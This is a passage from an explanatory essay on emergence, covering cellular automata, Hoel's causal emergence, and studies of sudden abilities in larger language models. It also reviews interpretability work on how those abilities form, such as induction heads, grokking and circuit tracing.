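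Under rule 146, a cell is live at the next step if it and both its neighbours are live now, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and recorded only whether each block was full, meaning all three cells were live. The full blocks followed a simple law. A block is full after three steps only if it and the blocks on both sides were full at the start.

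A solid run of live cells loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new run of three or more ever forms. A run of 31 will therefore shrink to a single cell in 15 steps, whatever is happening around it. We can predict this without simulating each step, but there is probably no such shortcut for predicting the state of every cell.

Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible, though it probably is. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, and the large-scale law they found for it is trivial, namely that a certain sequence of five cells never appears after the start. They could also combine rule 110 with a simple rule to make a system that is irreducible in detail but easy to predict in part, though only because they built it that way. They found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor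 measure of how complicated a physical system is, since people seldom need to predict every detail.

| Example | Shortcut to the exact outcome? | Short large-scale description? |
|---|---|---|
| Glider on its own | Yes | Yes |
| R pentomino's growth | None known | None known |
| 3-3 Life | None known | Yes, patterns shrink and settle |
| Rule 146 | None known | Yes, for solid runs |

In every row, simple rules for the cells produce everything that happens. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that emergence would stop people from viewing nature as a very complicated mechanism. Bedau replied that his kind of emergence needs complicated mechanisms, because a simulation can reproduce the behaviour of the whole only if the parts and their interactions are enough to produce it. A short description of the whole is also compatible with mechanism, since it leaves out most of what the parts do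 but adds no new influence on them.

### Where the structure comes from

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system by the source of their structure. In "knowledge-out" systems, complex behaviour comes from simple interactions among simple, nearly identical components. For example, a quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure. This is a collective property of its silicon and oxygen atoms, and it did not arise through design, learning or natural selection.

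"Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models, take in a large amount of structure from a complicated environment. Learning or evolution may have adjusted every component separately. Such a system can still have emergent properties, as when ants forage efficiently by laying chemical trails, but impressive behaviour is not enough to show emergence. A researcher must identify both the local mechanism and the large-scale variables that make a shorter description possible. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence of emergence in language models incomplete.

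One of their examples shows why. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last piece, and then suddenly work. The change looks dramatic from the outside, but the programmer put in every piece, and there may be no new large-scale organisation to describe.

The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than the names suggest. Krakauer and colleagues class flocking as knowledge-in because birds are products of evolution, but Gershenson mentions simulated "boids" that flock by following three simple rules: avoid collisions, match their neighbours' average velocity and stay close to them. Evolution may have given birds their habits, but birds with those habits need no further instructions to flock. The Game of Life also shows both kinds, since gliders appear in it without being designed, while Conway needed a great deal of knowledge to design a computer in it.

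Neither kind of system needs a non-mechanistic cause, since learning and evolution can be as mechanical as the formation of a crystal. The distinction helps identify where a system's intelligence comes from. Vinge's network and the Brussels word network are both knowledge-in, and much of their intelligence would come from their users.

### Causal emergence

Some researchers claim that large-scale descriptions are more than a convenient shorthand. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that causes can be stronger at the large scale than at the small scale, even when the small scale determines everything that happens. He and two colleagues introduced this idea, which he calls causal emergence, in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013).

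Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature of the room is necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the air molecules is not, because countless other arrangements would have given the same one. Hoel concludes that the temperature is a better answer to what caused the reading.

His original measure, effective information, is the answer to a question about an imaginary experiment. Suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and sees what state comes next. How much does the choice of state reveal about the result? In symbols,

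EI = H(E) − average of H(E | c),

where c is the state that the experimenter chose and E is the next state. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and n equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ n bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who does not know the experimenter's choice. The second is what remains, on average, for someone who does.

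Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C, each with probability one third. If it starts in D, it stays there.

- **Four separate states.** All four next states are equally likely overall, so H(E) is 2 bits. After A, B or C, there are three equally likely results and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After D there is none. The average is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, and EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.
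- **A, B and C as one group.** The system now has two states, the group and D, and always stays where it is. H(E) is 1 bit, no uncertainty remains, and EI = 1 bit.

By this measure, the two-state description is causally stronger, although it leaves out detail and follows completely from the four-state one. Grouping A with D and B with C instead reduces the effective information to about 0.08 bits, because it mixes states that behave differently.

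Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares the effect to the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on sending messages through a noisy channel. A good choice of large-scale states makes random movement among A, B and C irrelevant, just as a good code makes errors in the channel less harmful.

Critics object to the requirement that the experimenter choose every state equally often, because it means that changing the description also changes the experiment. The experimenter chooses D in a quarter of the trials when there are four states, but in half of them when there are two. If the experimenter continues to choose the group three quarters of the time and D one quarter, the two-state description has 0.81 bits of effective information, the same as the four-state description. The whole gain of 0.19 bits therefore came from choosing D more often.

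Hoel has defended equal weights by comparing them to a randomised trial, in which the experimenter assigns treatments regardless of how common they are in ordinary life. He also thinks it would be absurd to carry the weights over from the small scale, because someone measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would then have to account for the number of atoms in each. This is a fair point about experiments on switches, but it does not show that the switch has any influence that its atoms lack.

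Hoel's 2025 theory no longer depends on equal weights to detect causal emergence. One version of the new score divides the effective information by log₂ n, the maximum for a system with n states. The four-state description scores 0.81 ÷ 2 = 0.41. The two-state description scores 1 with equal weights and 0.81 with the weights carried over, so the score rises either way. Hoel also cites *Consilience in Causation* (2025), which compares many measures of causation that other researchers had proposed. All the measures showed causal emergence in some cases, under several ways of weighting the interventions.

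The reply answers the narrow objection, but the remaining gain is in efficiency and doesn't amount to an extra force. With the weights carried over, both descriptions give 0.81 bits of information about the future, and the score doubles only because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. The two-state description is more efficient because it makes fewer distinctions that have no effect on what comes next. That efficiency is a real fact about the system and close to what Krakauer and colleagues look for.

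Hoel says that the large scale can be fully reducible to the small scale and still make a causal contribution of its own. His claim depends on counting a more reliable connection as a stronger cause. The large scale gains causal strength by reducing uncertainty, so the gain disappears if every small-scale state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to.

### Three senses of "reducible"

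Hoel calls his large-scale states reducible, while other writers say that emergent properties are irreducible. They may still agree on all the facts, because "reducible" has at least three meanings.

In one sense, a system is reducible if it is made of nothing more than its parts. A glider in the Game of Life is only cells, and a traffic jam is only vehicles and their drivers. Few people who study emergence dispute this, and denying it would mean claiming that the system contains something else, such as an immaterial soul.

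Behaviour may be reducible in the sense that it can be **deduced in principle** from complete facts about the parts and how they interact. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Russ Abbott quotes in *Emergence Explained*, held that the laws of thunderstorms are mathematical consequences of the laws of air, water and radiation, even though meteorologists need the laws of thunderstorms. The R pentomino's 1,103 steps are also deducible in this sense, because a simulation is a long deduction.

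Behaviour may also be reducible in the sense that it is **predictable in practice**, which depends on the available information, time and computers. A process that is irreducible in Wolfram's sense may still be predictable if a computer can simulate its steps faster than they happen. People can easily simulate the R pentomino, for instance, but nobody can forecast a particular thunderstorm a year ahead.

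The physicist Philip Anderson, whose phrase "more is different" became a slogan for emergence, distinguished between the last two senses. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) quotes his remark that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not imply being able to "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws control all matter, but argued that scientists who know those laws still need new concepts and new research at every level, in psychology as much as in chemistry.

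Gershenson goes further, saying that reductionism has failed because interactions generate new information that was not in the starting conditions, so there are "no shortcuts to the future". The lack of shortcuts is a good argument against predictability in practice, but not against deducibility in principle. In the Game of Life, for example, the starting pattern and two rules fix every later step, whether or not there is a quicker way to work it out.

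The behaviour of a mechanical process must be deducible from its parts; it is not enough that the process is made of nothing else. The imaginary world with a special law for certain large patterns is made only of particles, yet the patterns' behaviour can't be deduced from them. Its inhabitants might still find the patterns easy to predict once they had learned the special law. Vinge's researchers, by contrast, failed to predict that their model would wake up, but their surprise is not evidence of a missing cause unless the result was also impossible to deduce from the model's parts, training and surroundings.

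## Sudden new abilities in larger language models

Developers of language models have had surprises a little like the one Vinge imagined. Several small models failed almost completely at a task, and then a much larger model of the same kind did it well. If abilities appear this way, one that matters for a singularity, such as skill at designing AI, might appear with little warning. A sudden new ability can also look like a sign that something other than ordinary mechanism is involved.

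### The 2022 reports

The overall quality of a language model is fairly easy to predict. Developers measure it by the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next. When they increase parameters, training text and computation together, the loss falls along a smooth curve that they call a scaling law.

Particular abilities do not always follow the curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a particular ability to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting it for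 a season. Addition is a tiny part of what a language model learns, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly.

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave such cases the name still used for them. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They collected published results for several families of models instead of training new ones, plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it, and looked for curves that stayed near random guessing and then rose well above it.

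Researchers have found dozens of abilities that appear suddenly in larger language models. For example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings called Word in Context. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design and, with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing, although extrapolating from smaller models would have led people to predict that it would fail.

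The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, although two older models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. A curve of test scores also does not show emergence in the sense that Krakauer and colleagues require, because it does not give a shorter description of what happens inside the network.

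### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. Many tests give a mark only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, an answer has L tokens, and the tokens are independent of one another, then

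accuracy on whole answers = p^L.

| Accuracy per token | 5-token answers | 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model that gets 80 per cent of tokens right seems unable to give 20-token answers, and one that gets 99 per cent right seems to have mastered them, even if accuracy per token improved gradually. The effect is weaker for short answers, but it could still account for part of the addition result. If every sum had a four-digit answer and each digit were an independent token, GPT-3's scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to getting about 32, 53 and 95 per cent of digits right. There was also no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the results can't show how sharp the rise was.

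Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted the wrong tokens instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they asked many more questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few right. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

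"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first, so moving that option from a distant last place to a close second earns nothing. The researchers also produced an "emergent" ability in image-recognition networks by counting a success only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

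Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were giving higher probabilities to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring method was an incomplete explanation for the sudden jumps, partly because some occurred on tasks that don't need long answers.

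Scores that give partial credit can also mislead. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000, so its partial-credit score might rise without any real improvement in arithmetic. They also object to the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps in BIG-Bench, which required the total rise in scores to be more than 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. If four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total rise would be only 8.5 times the typical step.

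An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a model which can almost do a task may be little more useful than one which can't do it at all. For example, a computer program with one wrong line may not run. So a jump in a graph can matter even if the scoring rule explains it. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that large language models could never have emergent abilities.

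### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Later experiments suggest that some thresholds are not products of the scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies throughout training and gave each copy 12 tests.

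On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. (At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 per cent.) Larger models reached a given loss with less training text, but model size otherwise made little difference. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right option.

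Scores began to rise abruptly at the threshold but climbed gradually after it. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one set of training data and one way of dividing text into tokens. Elhady and colleagues, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, found two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities, so loss alone cannot determine a model's abilities.

Gu and colleagues produced a sharper threshold in 2025. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu's team mixed invented biographies into web text and varied the proportion. When the biographies made up too small a share, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to memorise them. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds also appeared in the loss, which is a smooth measure. Gu and colleagues explain this by competition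 for limited capacity. A model does best by using its parameters for whatever reduces its total loss most, so it stores rare facts only once it has enough capacity left over.

Also in 2025, Sun and Wang looked for thresholds in a much larger population of models, analysing 1,186 on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve tests. Scores rose and fell in waves, and on three of the harder tests they declined among the largest models. This is good evidence that ability typically changes gradually with size, but weaker evidence about any one series of models. The population mixed models with different designs and training, so if each series jumped at a different size, the average would still look smooth.

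### Luck in training

Two training runs with the same design and data can produce different models if they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. In most studies of model size, researchers train only one model of each size, so they cannot distinguish the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

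In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

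Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. Someone who trains one network of each size will most likely see two failures followed by two successes, and may conclude that the ability needs the third size, even though networks of the smallest size sometimes learn it. Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum, since no network with fewer than three layers of units succeeded, but most runs failed until the networks were larger.

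The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure of error. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave random values to the last part of a model with half a billion parameters, then trained it further with 80 different seeds on news articles mixed with exam questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some runs scored close to zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with every seed. The groups differed mostly in whether the model had learned to answer in the form of a multiple-choice option, which is a modest ability. Retraining part of a model also differs from training one from scratch.

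In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed language models through complete training runs. They used Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs from different random seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it. Some of the smaller models never did, and the others learned it at widely different times. In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply.

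Baherwani and colleagues found that the jump in ability came when the model formed the attention patterns needed for the task. These patterns control which earlier words the model uses to predict the next one. The researchers took a copy of the model saved just before the jump and, at up to 16 places in the network, imposed the attention patterns from just after it. They changed nothing else, and the earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could.

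### Forecasting abilities

Researchers may be able to predict an ability if it depends on something that forms inside the network first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small networks on an artificial language, changing only the seed. All of them learned to continue repeated sequences, after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. This ability requires an attention pattern that picks out the previous word, so Howe tracked when that pattern formed. The networks gained the ability in almost exactly the order in which they had formed the pattern, and the warning came about 975 steps ahead, or 15 per cent of the time the ability took to appear.

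The training loss gave almost no warning. A rule based on it ranked the 30 networks equally well, but typically only 50 steps before the ability appeared, when the change was already under way.

Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new networks. The rule predicted a 300-step range in which the ability would appear, and this was correct for 10 out of 10 wider networks and 9 out of 10 networks that learned a different language. It gave no false alarms on six networks that could not develop the ability because their training data contained no repetition. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous word is useful for another reason, and the rule gave a false alarm on all ten networks that could not gain the ability. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in behaviour at the same moment as the internal sign.

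The method works only if researchers already know which ability to look for and what comes before it inside the network. But it shows that they can predict when a sudden ability will appear without working out every parameter, much as one can predict how a solid run shrinks under rule 146 without following every cell.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, forecast a model's abilities by measuring how well it predicts each next step of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be good at predicting the steps of a correct solution. They used this measure to rank 18 models on six hard reasoning tests, then compared the ranking with the models' actual scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, their method reached 0.81, while ranking by loss on ordinary web text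 reached 0.36. They also used early copies of a model to forecast its accuracy after up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

They add that many forecasts of particular abilities fail, and cite work by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of the fitted curves extrapolated reliably. Human forecasters have a mixed record too. CSET reports that researchers in a 2021 forecasting contest greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much better.

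A further difficulty is that abilities can change after the main training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model further on instructions and human preferences can substantially shift its performance without more of the main training. The wording of a request can also matter. For example, according to CSET, asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics. Researchers discovered this after the models had been trained.

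### Sudden, unpredicted and not mechanical

People who call a new ability "emergent" may mean that it was sudden, that nobody predicted it, or that the parts of the system did not produce it. Only the last would be evidence of a non-mechanistic process, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

Sudden changes are common in ordinary mechanisms. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, cite water turning to vapour, where the density changes sharply even though the forces between molecules vary smoothly. More direct evidence comes from language models, where Baherwani and colleagues brought out an ability early by changing particular attention patterns. A sudden gain can therefore have a cause inside the network that people can find and manipulate.

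As with the R pentomino, failing to predict an ability doesn't suggest that a cause is missing. A sudden change can also be predicted, as it was in Howe's networks.

Networks trained with different seeds turn out differently because they start with different numbers and see their examples in a different order. Calling these differences "random" can mislead, because repeating a run with the same seed and the same order of calculations produces the same network.

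Gradual and predictable progress would not rule out a non-mechanistic cause either. A special law for large networks could add a little ability with each extra parameter, producing a smooth curve. Examining the model's calculations is therefore more useful than examining the shape of the curve. A language model's output comes from arithmetic, and a strongly emergent power could affect the output only by changing the result of that arithmetic. CSET says that strong emergence certainly does not apply to these systems, and describes their unexpected abilities as "neither magical nor inexplicable".

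### Thresholds and warning time

If larger models really did gain the ability to do AI research suddenly, an intelligence explosion would be harder to predict. Tests on smaller models would show little of this ability, and the first clear sign might be a model that could already do the research. Developers would then have less time to prepare, especially if they immediately used the model to develop its successor.

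How quickly a new ability appears depends on how fast developers increase the size of their models. Graphs of emergent abilities usually show computation on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. Suppose an ability goes from nearly absent to reliable over one such step, and a company takes two years to increase its computation tenfold. The ability then takes two years to develop, which is not sudden in the everyday sense. But if the company trains only one model at the start of those two years and one at the end, it will see the ability appear all at once. Training and testing models of intermediate sizes would give it more warning.

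Schaeffer and colleagues' formula suggests another way steady progress could have a sudden effect. Suppose a research project has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that completes each step correctly 90 per cent of the time would finish about one project in eight without help, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time would finish about four in five. Real systems can correct some of their mistakes, so the actual rise may be less steep. Still, a company might go quite quickly from needing people at many points in a project to rarely needing them, even if the model itself crossed no threshold. Anyone measuring the success rate at each step would have warning of this change.

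In an article, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, concluded too confidently from Schaeffer and colleagues' work that "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". To forecast an ability, someone has to choose a suitable measure beforehand, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after others had reported the jumps. Zhao and colleagues' results also show that a forecast may give only the chance that a model of a certain size will have an ability. A company that trains just one very large model could, by luck, reach the ability earlier than anyone expected.

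A threshold would affect when an intelligence explosion could begin more than whether one would happen. If a model suddenly became able to do AI research but its later gains kept shrinking, as in Chalmers's example, progress would jump and then slow.

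## How abilities form inside a trained network

Baherwani and colleagues brought out an ability early by changing a few attention patterns. This located the ability inside the network but did not explain how it works. Developers often can't explain how whole models work either. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares developing them to growing a tomato plant. People can plant the seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

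Some researchers study how a trained network's abilities work by looking for circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. They have explained a few abilities in detail, mostly in small networks. In those cases, the ability is an ordinary algorithm that formed during training without anyone programming it.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a separate list of numbers for each token of the text and update the lists layer by layer. Most of the arithmetic for a token uses only that token's own list. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores each token so far and copies the most information from the tokens with the highest scores. The attention patterns in Baherwani's experiments consist of these scores.

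Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how two heads in different layers can continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later the word "Aunt" comes up again. If each word is one token, the heads work as follows:

1. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the list of the token after it. The list for "Sally" now records that "Aunt" came just before.
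2. At the second "Aunt", the head in the later layer gives a high score to any token whose list records that "Aunt" came just before it. "Sally" therefore gets a high score.
3. The later head copies information from "Sally" in a form that makes "Sally" more probable as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head, because it uses what followed a word last time to predict what will follow it now. The procedure works for any tokens. The researchers identified induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice, so that memorised training text could not help.

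Neither head can do this alone. The later head needs the information that the earlier one copied, so the model must have at least two layers. Ordinary one-layer models never developed induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They call this improvement in-context learning. In models with more than one layer, it rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, the probability a model gave the correct token was typically at most 1.16 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 1.5 times as high and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change also produced a visible bump in the overall training loss, whereas the effect of learning an ability such as arithmetic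 would be far too small to see.

The models' mistakes also fit the algorithm. Olsson and colleagues tested them on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which mentions the Dursleys several times. After the change, the models were better at completing the name "Dursleys". They were worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning may have appeared together because both depend on something else. For example, the models might have just learned to combine the results of different layers, which could help with many things besides induction. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the network so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than before. The researchers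 also removed induction heads from small trained models, and nearly all the in-context learning disappeared in those built only from attention heads.

They did not run the removal experiment on their largest models, so the evidence there is only that the two changes coincide. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the experiment to models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using artificial sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little difference. This is good evidence that models of this size rely on induction heads, at least on a task that suits those heads.

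Kendiukhov (2025) notes in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that the previous-token head forms before the induction head. This order explains why Howe could forecast when networks would learn to continue repeated sequences.

The engineers chose a design in which heads in different layers could work together, but they did not write the three steps. Ordinary text often repeats itself, so any small parameter change that helped the heads continue a repetition also reduced the loss, and training kept making such changes. The ability may appear abruptly because each head is of little use for continuing repetitions without the other.

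### A network that learned trigonometry

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described small networks that memorised their training examples, failed on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly began to get the new ones right. They called this grokking, after a word for thorough understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing. Its task was to add numbers that run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. So 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with no indication that 37 comes after 36.

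There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The network had learned to add by turning a pointer around a circle. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. Turn the pointer by *a* marks and then by *b* more, and it will point to the sum, since 113 marks make a full turn. The network recorded the position of the pointer by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. If *w* is the angle the pointer turns for each unit, the network calculated cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), and combined them using two identities that many people learn at school:

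cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gave every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest.

A single dial barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. One of the network's dials moved 14 marks per unit, so an answer that is wrong by 8 lands 8 × 14 = 112 marks away from the right one. That is one mark short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five dials, which moved 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit, and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

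To test this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's main layer with the simple trigonometric formula each seemed to be calculating. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five dials from the network's output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five dials reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the discarded part was mostly noise.

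Once they knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. They used two losses. The *restricted loss* measures how well a copy does using only the five dials. The *excluded loss* measures how well it does on the training sums without the dials, which indicates how far it relies on memorised answers.

| Passes through the training sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums | What was happening |
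|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high | The network memorises answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high | The dials take over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Memorised answers disappear |

The network built the dials gradually over thousands of passes, while its results on unseen sums hardly changed. Those results jumped only when the network lost the memorised answers, which had presumably been distorting them. It lost the memorised answers because the training procedure shrank every weight slightly at each step, and the dials could produce the answers with smaller weights. The networks never grokked without this shrinkage or something similar. The delay did not occur when there was enough training data.

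This jump differs from those that Schaeffer and colleagues traced to all-or-nothing marking, because even the loss on unseen sums, a smooth measure, dropped suddenly. Only a measure based on the mechanism showed the underlying steady progress. However, Nanda and colleagues could not have used their measures as a warning, because they needed the finished algorithm to construct them. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

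People cannot tell which algorithm a network uses just from what it can do. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that networks learn this kind of addition by one of two methods, which they called "Clock" and "Pizza". Researchers understand these methods better than they understand how training arrives at one or the other.

Circuits for facts also seem to develop in stages. In the research that Kendiukhov reviews, when a language model is trained further on new facts, it quickly forms a rough, unstable circuit for them. The circuit's layout then settles, and the remaining training makes the circuit more efficient.

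### Tracing circuits in large models

Nanda's network had one layer and one task. A large language model is harder to study, because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the layers of units in a language model. The second network has far more components, called features, and very few are active at once. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for a typical token. Many features correspond to something people can recognise, such as the city of Copenhagen.

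For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph in which arrows show how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. They calculate each contribution by multiplying the feature's activity by the strength of its connection to the next one. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model they studied completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features that favour the first letter of its starting word, and the paths meet at features that favour "DAG".

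Claude's method of addition was less tidy than the one Nanda found. For 36 + 59, some features favoured answers of roughly the right size. Another feature, active when adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, favoured answers ending in 5. No single path carried out the whole sum, and the researchers call the arrangement a "graph of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark found repeating patterns in how language models represent numbers, which suggest something like Nanda's dials. The two accounts may describe parts of the same method, since a dial can also keep track of the last digit.

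Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study other abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features that lead the model to reply that it cannot answer a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress these, but an invented name, such as "Michael Batkin", does not. If the suppression happens when the model lacks the relevant facts, the model may make up an answer.

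No single figure measures how much of a model's behaviour these graphs explain. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the original layers of an 18-layer model with the imitation, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 per cent of cases. The test was demanding because it left out the easy cases, in which the original model gave one token a probability above 80 per cent. In a representative graph, they traced 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features. The rest came from "error nodes", which are unexplained corrections for the difference between the imitation and the original.

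They also checked whether the graphs predict what happens when someone switches a feature off. The predicted and actual effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers but much worse for later ones.

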